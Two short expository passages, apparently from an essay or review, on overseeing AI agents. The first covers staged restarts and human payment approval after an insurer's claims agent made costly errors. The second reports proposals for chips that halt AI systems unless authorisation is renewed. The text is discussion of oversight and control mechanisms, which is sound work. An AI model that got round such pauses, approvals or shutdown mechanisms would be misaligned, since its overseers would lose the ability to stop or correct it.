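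When each mistake costs $19,350, sixty quotes aren't enough evidence to let the agent make payments without approval. They may be enough to restart it with a handler approving each payment, and after 300 quotes the insurer can remove that approval for small claims. If the error returns, the insurer goes back one step instead of shutting everything down again.

The handler who ordered the pause shouldn't have to prove it was justified before anyone investigates, or the next handler will hesitate to order one. The decision to restart should be made by someone who understands the fault and whose pay doesn't depend on how many claims go through that day. That may be hard to arrange in a small company, where an outside reviewer could decide instead.

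Perez also discusses researchers' proposals for chips that keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation at regular intervals. Systems running on these chips would stop by default, so stopping a dangerous one would no longer depend on anyone noticing the danger in time. But a missed renewal could halt a hospital's agents as easily as dangerous ones, and whoever renews the authorisation still needs good evidence about what the agents are doing.
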